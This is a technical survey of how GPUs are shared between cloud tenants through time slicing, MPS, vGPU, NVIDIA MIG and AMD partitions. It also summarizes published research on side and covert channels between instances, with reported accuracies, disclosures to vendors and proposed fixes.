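The main drawback is cost. A customer that needs eight cores but rents a 48-core server pays for six times as many cores as it needs, unless it has other work for the rest. The provider has to charge for the unused cores because it can't rent them to other tenants. Zhou (2023) calls bare-metal cloud servers, which one customer uses without a shared hypervisor, a niche product because dedicated hardware is so expensive. An instance that fills one processor of a two-processor server would cost about half as much as the whole server if prices rise in proportion to size. It would keep other tenants out of its L3 cache but not necessarily out of its memory channels.

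## How can a GPU's cache and memory be divided between tenants?

Reserving a GPU for one customer is often even more wasteful than reserving a CPU. Data center GPUs are expensive, yet their utilization can be as low as 10% when they run trained AI models (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM*). Most ways of sharing a GPU between tenants divide only its computing time or its memory capacity. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of some NVIDIA GPUs, also divides the cache and the paths to memory.

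### The parts of a GPU

A GPU computes in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are roughly like a CPU's cores but more numerous. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data center GPU, has 132. Each SM has a private L1 cache, and all the SMs share an L2, the GPU's last-level cache. The L2 consists of slices, like the LLC in Intel's server processors. A crossbar, a network of switches, carries requests from the SMs to the slices. When the L2 does not hold the requested data, a memory controller fetches it from the GPU's own DRAM. Data center models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of DRAM that can deliver far more data per second than a server's main memory.

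A GPU's L1 caches, unlike a CPU's, can hold different values for the same line. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) had two SMs write different values to one line, and each SM's L1 cache kept its own value. When one SM then removed the line from the L2, the other SM still had its copy. Since the GPU does not keep these copies consistent, it should not need a coherence directory to track them. Unlike the directory attack on Intel servers, filling a GPU's L2 therefore cannot force a victim's data out of its L1 caches.

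### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, NVIDIA GPUs use time slicing, in which one program gets the whole GPU for a few milliseconds at most before the GPU switches to the next. Each switch takes about 100 microseconds, according to Xing and colleagues.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once. An operator can limit each program to a percentage of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), but the programs still share the caches, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, according to *Concepts* in NVIDIA's MIG guide. One program's error can also affect the others. NVIDIA designed MPS for programs that cooperate, although some operators use it for unrelated ones.

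NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) lets several VMs share a GPU. In its usual form, each VM has a fixed part of the GPU's memory, but the VMs take turns on the SMs.

| Method | SMs | L2 cache | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Programs take turns | Shared | Shared | All of it goes to the running program |
| MPS | Programs run together, with optional limits | Shared | Shared | Shared |
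| vGPU | VMs take turns | Shared | Fixed part for each VM | All of it goes to the running VM |
| MIG | Separate for each instance | Separate slices | Separate | Separate channels |

### What leaks without partitions

When tenants take turns on the GPU, their requests never compete for the crossbar or the memory channels. This prevents attacks that rely on simultaneous requests, but not those that rely on state that persists between turns. Zhang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPUs empty the L1 caches at every switch. The L2 keeps its contents, so an observer can still use Prime+Probe there by filling the cache before the victim's turn and probing it afterward.

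Timing the observer's reads is unreliable because a GPU's clock speed varies. An RTX 3080 graphics card runs at 210 to 2,100 MHz, and an L2 hit at full speed takes as many clock cycles as an L2 miss at about 550 MHz. Instead of timing reads, Zhang and colleagues used an instruction that discards cached data without saving it to memory, so the values left in the observer's memory revealed which lines the victim had displaced. They also had to count how many lines each set had lost, because a victim runs long enough in each turn to touch nearly every set.

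They recorded this activity for five seconds at a time while the Chrome browser displayed one of 50 popular websites. A machine-learning classifier identified the site with over 98% average accuracy on each of three consumer graphics cards. A classifier trained on one computer was 97.7% accurate on another with the same GPU model. A week after training, when many of the sites had changed, accuracy had fallen to 82.4%. In a second experiment, they identified which letter a user had pressed on an on-screen keyboard, with 68% to 98% accuracy depending on the card.

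These results come from conditions that favored the observer, who ran a program on the victim's own computer while the victim visited only sites the classifier had been trained on. Zhang and colleagues expected the attack to work between vGPU tenants too, but did not test this.

In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked across VMs through the TLB, which caches recent address translations. NVIDIA's GPUs have three levels of TLB, and all the SMs share the last one. vGPU gives each VM its own memory but does not divide the last-level TLB, so translations for one VM displace those of another.

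The test server had an NVIDIA A10 GPU, set up like the vGPU machines that Microsoft Azure rents out. The observer trained a classifier in its own VM and then used it to identify which of 100 websites a victim was viewing in a separate Windows VM. The classifier was right 91% of the time, with accuracy of 100% for 44 of the sites and 45% for the two worst.

The researchers also showed that an opponent in the video game Counter-Strike 2 who shared a player's GPU could tell whether the player was moving or lying in wait. In one test on each of four game maps, the opponent then picked out the player's hiding place from six likely spots. After reviewing the report, NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug, but said newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better.

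Emptying the L2 and the TLB after every turn would prevent both attacks. Zhang and colleagues expected emptying the L2 to cause limited slowdown, since switches happen only every few milliseconds. Jin and colleagues were more pessimistic about the TLB, because each program would have to rebuild its translations every turn through slow searches in memory.

Even that would not hide how long a neighbor's turns last. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that three generations of NVIDIA graphics cards limit each turn to about two milliseconds, but end it sooner if the program runs out of work. Their observer program runs an empty loop that needs slightly more than one turn, so it has to wait for the neighbor's turn before it can finish. Its total time therefore reveals how long the neighbor ran.

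The sequence of turn lengths was enough to identify which of 20 neural network designs a victim was training. The average F1 score, which combines how often the identifications were correct with how many cases they caught, was 94.4%. It remained high when the victim trained on images the observer had not seen. When other programs also used the GPU, the score averaged 73.7% and fell to 50.2% in the worst case, where the amount of background activity had changed since the observer trained its classifier. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both programs ran on one computer and not in separate VMs.

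Giving every tenant turns of the same length would stop this attack, whereas dividing the cache would not. NVIDIA's vGPU scheduler has settings that do this, but its default, "best effort", lets VMs compete for the GPU's time. Jin and colleagues measured turns of varying length on the cloud providers Azure and Vultr, and concluded that both used the default. Fixed turns go unused when a tenant is idle, as do fixed slots in a memory controller.

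### How MIG divides the hardware

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the GPU into instances that run at the same time, each with its own SMs, L2 slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels. NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and now also offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin data center GPUs.

On the A100 and H100, MIG builds instances from memory slices and SM slices. A memory slice is about an eighth of the GPU's memory, together with the controllers and L2 cache that serve it. An SM slice is about a seventh of the available SMs. Operators must choose a combination of slices from a list of profiles. The smallest profile on an 80 GB H100, 1g.10gb, has one SM slice and 10 GB of memory.

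NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* gives this profile an eighth of the L2 and of the memory, and allows up to seven such instances. A sample listing in *nvidia-smi*, a set of notes on NVIDIA's command-line tool, shows 16 SMs for each one. On an H100 with 50 MB of L2, the shares are:

| Resource | Whole GPU | One 1g.10gb instance | Seven instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 132 | 16 | 112 |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 6.25 MB | 43.75 MB |
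| Memory | 80 GB | 10 GB | 70 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Even with all seven instances in use, 20 SMs and an eighth of the memory system remain idle. Larger profiles can also waste capacity. A 3g.40gb instance has three SM slices and four memory slices, so two such instances use all the memory and leave one SM slice without any.

NVIDIA's documents are not entirely clear about how much cache each profile gets. NVIDIA lists the H100's 1g.20gb profile with a quarter of the memory but only an eighth of the L2 cache, although it defines a memory slice to include the corresponding cache. It lists the comparable profile on the newer B200 with a quarter of both.

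An operator can split a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the GPU instance's L2 cache and memory. Two tenants in different compute instances of the same GPU instance could therefore evict each other's cache lines. To prevent this, a provider has to give each tenant its own GPU instance.

### MIG compared with CAT and page coloring

Intel's CAT gives each tenant some of the ways in every slice, whereas MIG gives each tenant whole slices. On an H100, an instance can use all 16 ways of its own L2 slices. It can store data only in its own memory, so its data can be cached only in the L2 slices that serve that memory.

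In this respect MIG resembles page coloring. But tenants with different page colors usually share memory channels, whereas MIG instances have separate ones, as do Marghera tenants that each receive their own chiplets and DRAM channel.

Instances share no L2 sets or memory, so Prime+Probe, Flush+Reload and occupancy attacks on the L2 should fail between them. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) confirmed on an H100 that instances cannot evict each other's L2 lines, but found that some instructions run in one instance still affect timing in others.

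MIG also has the main drawback of page coloring, because an instance that needs more cache has to take more memory. It is less flexible than page coloring. An H100 can have only seven instances, compared with 32 page colors on the server that Liu and colleagues attacked. An operator can change the MIG layout only while the affected part of the GPU is idle. After a provider has created and removed several instances, the free slices may be in the wrong places for a larger one.

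### Does each instance keep its bandwidth?

NVIDIA promises that an instance keeps the same L2 allocation and DRAM bandwidth even when other instances saturate theirs. That promise is stronger than what a limit on average traffic, such as Intel's Memory Bandwidth Allocation, can offer, because each instance has its own memory channels.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested the practical effect of partitioning in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. They divided an A100 into two equal instances, each with three SM slices, and ran the same image-recognition model in both. They ran the first copy at the highest rate it could sustain alone, gradually raised the second copy's rate, and counted how often the first missed its deadline.

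With a medium-sized model, MIG kept missed deadlines close to zero however fast the neighbor ran. More deadlines were missed under MPS, and the most under ordinary time slicing. With a large model, some deadlines were missed even under MIG when the neighbor ran fast. Martín and colleagues concluded that MIG does not provide complete isolation.

The experiment does not establish that bandwidth was the cause, because it timed whole inferences and both copies also depended on the same host computer and on the PCIe connection between it and the GPU, which MIG is not guaranteed to isolate. A direct test would measure one instance's bandwidth while another instance saturated its own memory channels. Xing and colleagues say memory bandwidth is generally hard to isolate when programs run side by side, but they still list MIG among the methods that guarantee performance.

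The same experiments show what isolation costs. On half of the A100, the large models ran as fast as they had with the whole GPU. The smaller ones lost between 9% and 20% of their maximum rate, apparently because they depend more on scheduling and memory bandwidth:

| Model | Whole GPU, inferences per second | One of two MIG instances |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 |
| ViT L 32 | 55 | 55 |
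| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 |
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 |
| ViT B 16 | 95 | 76 |

Martín and colleagues also tested Green Contexts, a newer NVIDIA feature that reserves SMs for a program but does not divide the cache or memory. On a small Jetson Orin Nano, two programs with separate SMs still slowed each other down. Together they drew close to the device's 20-watt power limit, and the clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum. On a larger model with more power available, the interference almost disappeared. Tenants with separate SMs can therefore still affect each other through a shared power limit.

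### Partitions on AMD's GPUs

AMD's MI300X has separate settings for dividing its compute units and its memory. Its eight compute chiplets, each with its own L2 cache, act as a single GPU in one mode. In another, called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX), each chiplet appears to software as a separate GPU, so programs on different chiplets do not share an L2.

Partitions can still share memory in CPX mode. The default memory setting, NPS1, spreads every partition's data over all the HBM stacks. The alternative, NPS4, divides the memory into four regions, but CPX has eight compute partitions, so two share each region and the part of AMD's last-level cache that serves it. CPX with NPS4 therefore divides the hardware less completely than MIG does, unless the operator leaves one partition in each pair empty.

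Gu and colleagues consider CPX similar to MIG and told AMD about the timing effects they found on NVIDIA's hardware. They did not have an AMD GPU to test for the same problem.

### Coloring a GPU in software

GPUs without hardware partitions can use page coloring, which chooses each program's physical pages so that programs use different parts of the L2 cache and memory. Fractional GPUs, a 2019 research project, did this and also reserved SMs for each program. It aimed for predictable performance, not protection against spying.

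A later system, SGDRC, controls both SMs and memory for neural networks that share a GPU. Xing and colleagues compared ten sharing methods and credit SGDRC with high utilization and guaranteed performance. MIG does not offer both because its partitions cannot adapt to changing demand. But SGDRC relies on MPS, so one program's failure can affect the others, which makes it a poor fit for tenants who do not trust each other.

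Coloring is also difficult on recent NVIDIA GPUs. According to Jin and colleagues, the functions that choose an L2 set are highly nonlinear and remain unknown despite attempts to reverse-engineer them, so methods for finding colors in XOR functions, such as those Hofmann and colleagues developed for CPUs, would not be enough. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, allocates memory in 2 MB pages by default. If one such page maps to every part of the L2, as it does in many CPU caches, coloring would require smaller pages, which cause more TLB misses. Coloring the L2 would also leave the last-level TLB shared.

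### What NVIDIA promises

Unlike Intel with CAT, NVIDIA presents MIG as a way to separate a cloud provider's customers. According to its guide, each instance has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system", and MIG provides "enhanced isolation for customers". Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA goes further in its white paper on confidential computing, where it lists cache side channels as mitigated.

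NVIDIA was more cautious when Kim and colleagues reported the time-slicing attack. It replied that such side channels are hard to eliminate entirely without a large loss of performance. For highly sensitive work, it recommended using MIG or confidential computing to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU.

Combining MIG with confidential computing would let several customers share a GPU without having to trust the cloud provider. NVIDIA says on its product page that its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can isolate MIG instances with confidential computing, but other evidence suggests that customers cannot yet use this combination. Gu and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not released the necessary driver, and a reply in *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, said the combination was "not currently supported". NVIDIA's release notes for the B200 describe a mode that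 gives each confidential VM a whole GPU. In another forum thread, a user pointed out that NVIDIA's newer white paper no longer seemed to cover several tenants sharing one GPU.

### What clouds sell

Clouds that rent fractions of a GPU to separate customers often use vGPUs. Jin and colleagues list Azure, Vultr, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud as vGPU sellers. One of Azure's VM types comes with 8 GB of an A10's 24 GB of memory, so three customers can share the GPU. Azure offered the series that includes this type in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025. Customers who share a GPU this way have separate memory but share the TLB that Jin and colleagues exploited.

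One reason for choosing vGPU is that virtual desktops and cloud games need graphics, which MIG did not originally support. NVIDIA has since added MIG graphics profiles for its RTX PRO Blackwell GPUs. An RTX PRO 6000 can run up to four MIG instances with graphics support, so a provider could now use MIG for desktops and games too.

Cloud providers offer MIG, but their guides mostly describe customers dividing GPUs they already rent. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* explains how to do this with Amazon's service for running containers, and says that a workload in one instance "cannot affect a workload on another". Scaleway, a French cloud provider, shows customers how to list the MIG profiles on their H100 machines. Neither guide describes renting instances of one GPU to different customers. When a customer divides a rented GPU, MIG separates that customer's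 programs from each other, or from those of the customer's own users.

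## What have attacks on partitioned GPUs shown?

MIG's division of the L2 cache has held up well against ordinary cache attacks. The leaks researchers have found are in other hardware and software that MIG instances still share. Through these leaks, an observer in one instance has learned which AI model another instance was running and how long its answers were, but not their text.

### The last-level TLB

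*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack across MIG instances. NVIDIA did not list the TLBs among the resources that MIG divides, so the researchers examined the TLBs on the A30 and A100, two data center GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

Researchers first worked out the size and layout of each TLB with MIG switched off. With MIG on, an instance should have had only part of the last-level TLB, but the measurements did not change. Tests with two instances confirmed that both used the whole last-level TLB and could evict each other's entries. CAT has a similar gap because it divides the LLC but not the coherence directory.

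A miss in this TLB is easy to detect. Reads took less than 850 clock cycles when any of the TLBs held the translation, and almost always more than 1,250 when none did. There is also little noise from other tenants. Each entry covers 16 pages of 2 MB, and the second-level TLB, which instances do not share, has 2,048 entries:

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

No instance on these GPUs has more than 40 GB of memory, so programs rarely need the shared TLB after startup.

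Zhang and colleagues tested a covert channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider that used MIG to rent parts of one GPU to different customers. Using several accounts of their own, they got three tenants onto one A100. The sender and receiver had a quarter of the GPU each, and the third tenant had the other half:

| Other activity on the GPU | Kilobits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.36 | 0.23% |
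| Third tenant trains an image-recognition model | 31.30 | 0.22% |
| Sender's own instance trains the same model | 25.42 | 0.47% |

With pauses between the bits, the channel carried about 17 kilobits per second without any errors, unless the sender's own instance was busy.

A side-channel attacker has less activity to observe, because the victim uses the shared TLB mainly while it is loading. In a preliminary experiment on an A30, the observer monitored the TLB for the first 30 seconds of a training run and tried to identify which of six machine-learning frameworks the victim was using. A classifier trained on 100 recordings per framework was right every time, even when the victim trained a different model or used different data.

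The researchers reported the side channel to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published. Gu and colleagues later wrote that NVIDIA's next generation, Hopper, no longer has this side channel, but they cite NVIDIA for this and describe no test of their own.

### The connection to the host

In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks in the parts of a GPU outside its SMs and caches, such as the circuits that decode video. They demonstrated most of these leaks only under MPS, which does not isolate tenants. The exception was the leak through the PCIe connection to the host computer.

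Researchers split an A100 into seven equal instances and timed how long one of them took to copy data from main memory. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once, so the instances were competing for the same bandwidth. A covert channel based on this delay carried 6.8 kilobits per second with a 3.3% error rate.

For the side channel, the victim ran one of 12 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. It kept some of the model's weights in main memory and moved them to the GPU as needed, a common way to run a model too large for the GPU's memory. The observer, who needed no special privileges, read a counter of PCIe traffic every 20 milliseconds. A classifier identified the model from these readings with 93.75% accuracy.

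Gu and colleagues point out, however, that a model hardly uses PCIe during inference if it fits in its instance's memory, and that traffic from other devices would disturb the observer's measurements. NVIDIA also doesn't promise that MIG isolates PCIe, so this attack, unlike the TLB attack, does not contradict the company's claims. Miao and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receiving the report.

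### Memory barriers on the H100

Gu and colleagues attacked the part of the GPU that MIG does divide, the L2 cache, and used the newer Hopper generation.

Gu and colleagues found only one way for an instance to evict another's cache lines. When a program ended and the driver destroyed its context (the GPU's equivalent of a process), the GPU emptied the L2 slices of every instance. They consider this hard to exploit because it happens rarely, although an observer might learn from it that some neighbor's program had just finished.

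The attack instead relies on memory barriers. A GPU may reorder a program's reads and writes, and a barrier makes a thread's earlier ones finish before its later ones begin. A barrier can apply within a small group of threads, across the whole GPU, or across the whole computer. The two wider kinds affected the L2 slices of every instance.

Gu and colleagues found this with NVIDIA's profiler, a tool that counts hardware events. In one GPU instance, they ran a program that only counted in a loop. The profiler reported about 2,000 L2 requests when the program ran alone, and about 43,000 when a program in another instance kept sending work to the GPU. Almost all the additional requests were memory barriers, which the counting program never issued.

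The profiler usually requires administrator privileges, so a real observer would have to rely on timing. Ordinary reads took 0.6% longer on average when a neighbor triggered barriers, but individual timings varied too much to be useful. The researchers then tried a variant of the read instruction that seems to enforce stricter ordering. It slowed by 0.7%, about 11 cycles in 1,570, but its timings were steady enough to show whether the neighbor was active.

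#### What triggers the barriers

Application programmers seldom write these barriers. The GPU's driver seems to issue them, most often when the CPU gives the GPU a new function to run. NVIDIA calls such a function a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Producing one answer with the small language model GPT-Neo 1.3B took about 19,000 kernel launches and fewer than 1,000 of the other operations that trigger barriers. The observer can therefore treat the barriers as a record of when the victim launched kernels.

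As a covert channel, this is slow. The sender launches kernels for a 1 and stays idle for a 0. Gu and colleagues report the channel's capacity, which allows for errors:

capacity = raw rate × (1 − *H*(*e*))

Here *e* is the fraction of wrong bits, and *H*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with that probability. At an error rate of 10%, for example, *H*(*e*) is 0.47 bits, so the channel's capacity would be 53% of its raw rate. The highest capacity reached was 1.57 kilobits per second, about a twentieth of the TLB channel's rate.

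Any tenant's kernel launches disturb the measurements, and the observer cannot tell whose they are. The channel became slower but kept working when other programs ran on the GPU:

| Launches per second by each other program | Capacity with one other program | Capacity with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 kilobits per second | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

#### Identifying the model

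Different language models perform different sequences of operations, and each operation takes a characteristic time, so the intervals between kernel launches form a pattern that depends on the model. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 models from Hugging Face, 300 times each, with varying prompts. Each three-second recording contained 15,000 measurements. A neural network identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%.

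The same method worked on a program that searches a graph, a network of connected points. The number of kernels and their running times depend on the graph's size and structure, so the observer could tell, with an F1 score of 98.4%, which of five social networks the victim was analyzing.

#### Counting the tokens

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill kernels run longer than decoding kernels, so their launches are further apart and the observer can see where decoding begins.

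The decoding time then reveals the number of tokens in the answer. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, answers of 30 to 32 tokens took between about 1.7 and 1.9 seconds to decode, or just under 0.06 seconds per token. The observer took a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds, or nearly 300 per token. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, it inferred the exact number 97.4% of the time.

Prompt length is harder to determine. A longer prompt makes prefill only slightly longer because the model processes all the tokens together. For Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that the researchers considered it very difficult to infer the prompt's length.

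#### Where the attack fails

The token counts rest on the assumption that the victim answers one prompt at a time. Servers with many users normally process prompts in batches, so an observer could see when each answer in a batch ended but could not match the lengths to particular prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG instances are more likely to serve light, personal use, where one prompt at a time is common. That is plausible for a small instance, but they give no data on how customers use MIG.

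The side channels also depend on the GPU's generation. They worked on the H200, another Hopper GPU, but not on the Ampere-generation A30 and A100. Barriers cross between instances on the Ampere GPUs too, so the covert channel still works, but launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier. A victim on an Ampere GPU might still leak information if it often copied or freed memory. On both generations, the results were the same with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025.

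Gu and colleagues ran every test on their own machines, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in a commercial cloud.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private until that October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper, but said that the newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly, which makes the signal harder to separate from the noise. This suggests that the leak is weaker on Blackwell but may still exist. AMD investigated the attack on its own GPUs and said it planned to advise customers to follow established practices against side channels.

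### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the system moves data closer to the GPU if the GPU uses it often. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks in this process, one in hardware and one in software.

The hardware leak comes from the counters that record how often the GPU reads each part of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the system moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into the GPU's own memory. There are only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and each covers 2 MB:

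256 × 2 MB = 512 MB

Programs that use more memory than this compete for counters, as they do for cache lines, and MIG does not divide the counters between instances. An observer can bring the count for one of its pages close to 256, wait, and then make the last few reads. If the page does not move, another program has probably taken over the counter, so the count restarted from zero.

The software leak comes from the driver, which carries out each page move. Tenants on a GH200 run in containers, each with its own MIG instance, but they all share the host's driver, so work for one tenant can delay a page move for another. On an otherwise idle machine, the observer could make 20 to 30 more reads before its page moved, and a larger number meant that the driver was busy.

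The counters made a better covert channel than the driver's delays. They carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with about 5% when the sender and receiver used two sets of counters. The delays carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but the message got through in only about half the runs.

For side channels, the driver's delays were more useful, because almost any program uses the driver. The counters notice only programs whose GPU code reads the CPU's memory, and the researchers had to modify the victim programs in that test so that they did. The observer's average F1 scores were:

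| What the observer identified | Leak | Candidates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified GPU benchmark | Counters | 10 | 94.5% |
| Sample GPU program | Driver delays | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language model | Driver delays | 20 | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmark | Driver delays | 25 | 89.0% |

The last row is the most surprising because the victim did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues explain that the driver needs a lock on a process's memory map, and that CPU threads hold this lock while they allocate or free memory. But they describe the lock as belonging to a single process, which does not fully explain how a victim in another container delays the observer. The result may well be right despite this gap.

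A classifier trained on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, identified 72% of the models on a GH200 with a different driver version, rented from the cloud company Lambda. Random guessing would identify 5%. An attacker who cannot train on the victim's machine should therefore expect noticeably worse results than the main figures.

The observer estimated token counts by using the driver's delays to detect when the victim's program shut down. Across 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, estimates of the combined length of prompt and answer were off by an average of 4.6 tokens, with true totals ranging from 23 to 146. The model produced a token about every 0.3 seconds, so the average error corresponds to roughly a second and a half, far less precise than the timing in the H100 attack. The test recordings seem to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so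 accuracy on new prompts is unknown. Like the H100 attack, this one assumes that the victim answers one prompt at a time.

NVIDIA acknowledged these findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection, because the delays arise in the driver. They seem to be right, since containers with separate links could still have to wait for the same software. NVIDIA's argument that the leaked information is coarse is harder to dismiss. The researchers' main side-channel experiments identify programs and estimate lengths, and whether that is a security problem depends on what the tenant needs to hide.

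NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each tenant its own driver by putting each tenant in a separate VM, which would seem to solve the software half of the problem. It can also assign each VM its own MIG instance, a combination that NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* recommends for "multi-tenant environments" that need strong isolation. The GH200 cannot use this combination because vGPU does not support Arm processors.

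Combining MIG with vGPUs, where that option is available, does not stop every leak. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, *MIGraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026) demonstrates leakage between MIG instances through contention over page faults, even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU. A page fault occurs when a program uses memory that the GPU cannot currently reach, so software has to supply the page. Separate drivers in the VMs are therefore not enough if handling a fault still depends on something the VMs share.

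### Links between GPUs

Large AI models often run on several GPUs connected by NVLink. MIG divides the resources within each GPU, so it cannot stop programs on different GPUs from competing for NVLink.

*NVBleed* (2025) demonstrates covert and side channels over NVLink on two older systems, a local server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. In the faster covert channel, a sender on one GPU slowed a receiver's traffic from another GPU. This channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second, more than twice the rate of the TLB channel, with 4.78% errors.

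The attack in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) uses the link between GPUs to reach another GPU's L2 cache. When a program on one GPU reads memory that belongs to a second GPU, the second GPU caches the data in its own L2, where the program can compete with a victim for space.

These GPUs are too old to have MIG, so the experiments do not show how well such attacks would work on an H100. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) gives two reasons to expect difficulties. The observer needs access to the other GPU's memory, which the H100's confidential computing mode may not allow. The H100's L2 cache is 1.25 times as large as the A100's, so the observer would have more lines to fill and monitor. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that attacks that must saturate a link become harder as links get faster.

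These attacks can cross between cloud customers only if those customers share NVLink connections. The Google Cloud test used the GPUs of a single rented machine, so it did not show a leak from one customer to another. NVIDIA says that tenants who do not trust each other never share NVLink. If that is right, the attacks threaten only a customer that runs other people's programs on its own machines. But that protection comes from how providers assign GPUs and configure the links, not from MIG.

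### What the leaks reveal about AI inference

The observers in these attacks learned which framework or model the victim was using, roughly or exactly how many tokens it processed, and what kind of program it was running. None of the attacks recovered a model's weights, a prompt or an answer.

This follows from what the observers could measure. The number of kernels a model launches and the time each takes depend on the model's structure and the number of tokens, but hardly at all on which tokens they are. Gao and colleagues could reconstruct text only because shared memory revealed which table row the model read for each token. Nobody has found an equally detailed signal between MIG instances.

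The identification results also depend on a list of candidates, because the classifiers chose among 6 frameworks, 12 models or 20 models that the researchers had already recorded. At best, they would label a model outside the list as a similar one. Two versions of a model with different weights would probably launch the same kernels in the same order, so this method should reveal the type of model but not what it was trained to do.

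Even so, the information can be useful to an attacker. Gu and colleagues point out that many models are specialized, so a model's identity can suggest what the victim is doing. It can also help an attacker craft inputs that exploit the model's known weaknesses. Some services send each question to the model that suits it best, so the choice of model reveals something about the question. Token counts can hint at the task, since summarizing usually involves a long prompt and a short answer. Gu and colleagues take the point about token counts from earlier work and did not measure how often such guesses are correct.

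A covert channel can carry weights or text, but only if the victim is running malicious software, such as a framework that someone has tampered with. At the 31.36 kilobits per second that Zhang and colleagues reached on Puzl Cloud, a 128-bit encryption key would take 4 milliseconds, and a prompt of 1,000 characters about a quarter of a second. A model with 1.3 billion weights of 16 bits each would take much longer:

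1.3 billion × 16 bits ÷ 31,360 bits per second ≈ 663,000 seconds

This is almost eight days. Like other cloud covert channels, this one matters mainly to tenants who keep sensitive programs off the internet.

Future attacks might reveal more. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say that an observer with a page in the same 2 MB of memory as a victim's page could estimate, to within 5%, how many times the victim's GPU program had read the victim's page. The two pages share a counter, which keeps its count after a program ends as long as something else is using the GPU. An exact count can reveal a secret if the secret affects how many times the program reads the page. The researchers propose this as future work and did not use it to recover a secret.

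### Proposed fixes

The most direct fix is to partition the remaining shared resources as well. NVIDIA appears to have done this for the TLB on Hopper, but hardware changes do not help customers who use older GPUs.

For those GPUs, Zhang and colleagues proposed a guard program that runs in a spare MIG instance. It monitors the shared TLB and fills the TLB's buffers with noise when it detects unusual activity. Their prototype disrupted the covert channel without slowing the other tenants, one of whom took about 79 minutes to train a model with or without the guard. But the provider cannot rent out the spare instance, which takes at least a seventh of an A100's available SMs, and constant monitoring uses more power. This is the only fix for a MIG leak whose designers report building and testing it.

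| Leak | Proposed fix | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | A fixed share of the bandwidth for each instance | A busy tenant cannot use an idle neighbor's share |
| Memory barriers | Random barriers from a second instance | The victim has to rent that instance |
| Memory barriers | Fewer, longer kernels | Extensive reprogramming |
| Page-migration counters | Separate counters for each instance | New hardware |
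| Shared driver | A separate driver for each instance | Unavailable on Arm, and the leak may move elsewhere |
| NVLink | Monitoring for unusual traffic | Detects attacks only after they begin |

Miao and colleagues suggest shaping PCIe traffic, as Deutsch and colleagues did for requests to main memory, instead of dividing the bandwidth into fixed shares, but they leave this for later work.

A victim can hide its kernel launches by issuing barriers at random times. Gu and colleagues suggest issuing them from a second instance, because barriers from the victim's own instance would slow its reads and writes considerably, while those from another instance barely affect them. Combining many short kernels into a few long ones would give the observer less to detect, but programmers often depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which use short kernels and which they cannot rewrite.

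Separating the counters would also leave each tenant with fewer of them. If NVIDIA gave each of seven instances one of the eight sets, an instance could track reads to only 64 MB of the CPU's memory at a time instead of 512 MB. More of its pages would lose their counts before reaching 256, so the system would move less data to memory the GPU can read quickly.

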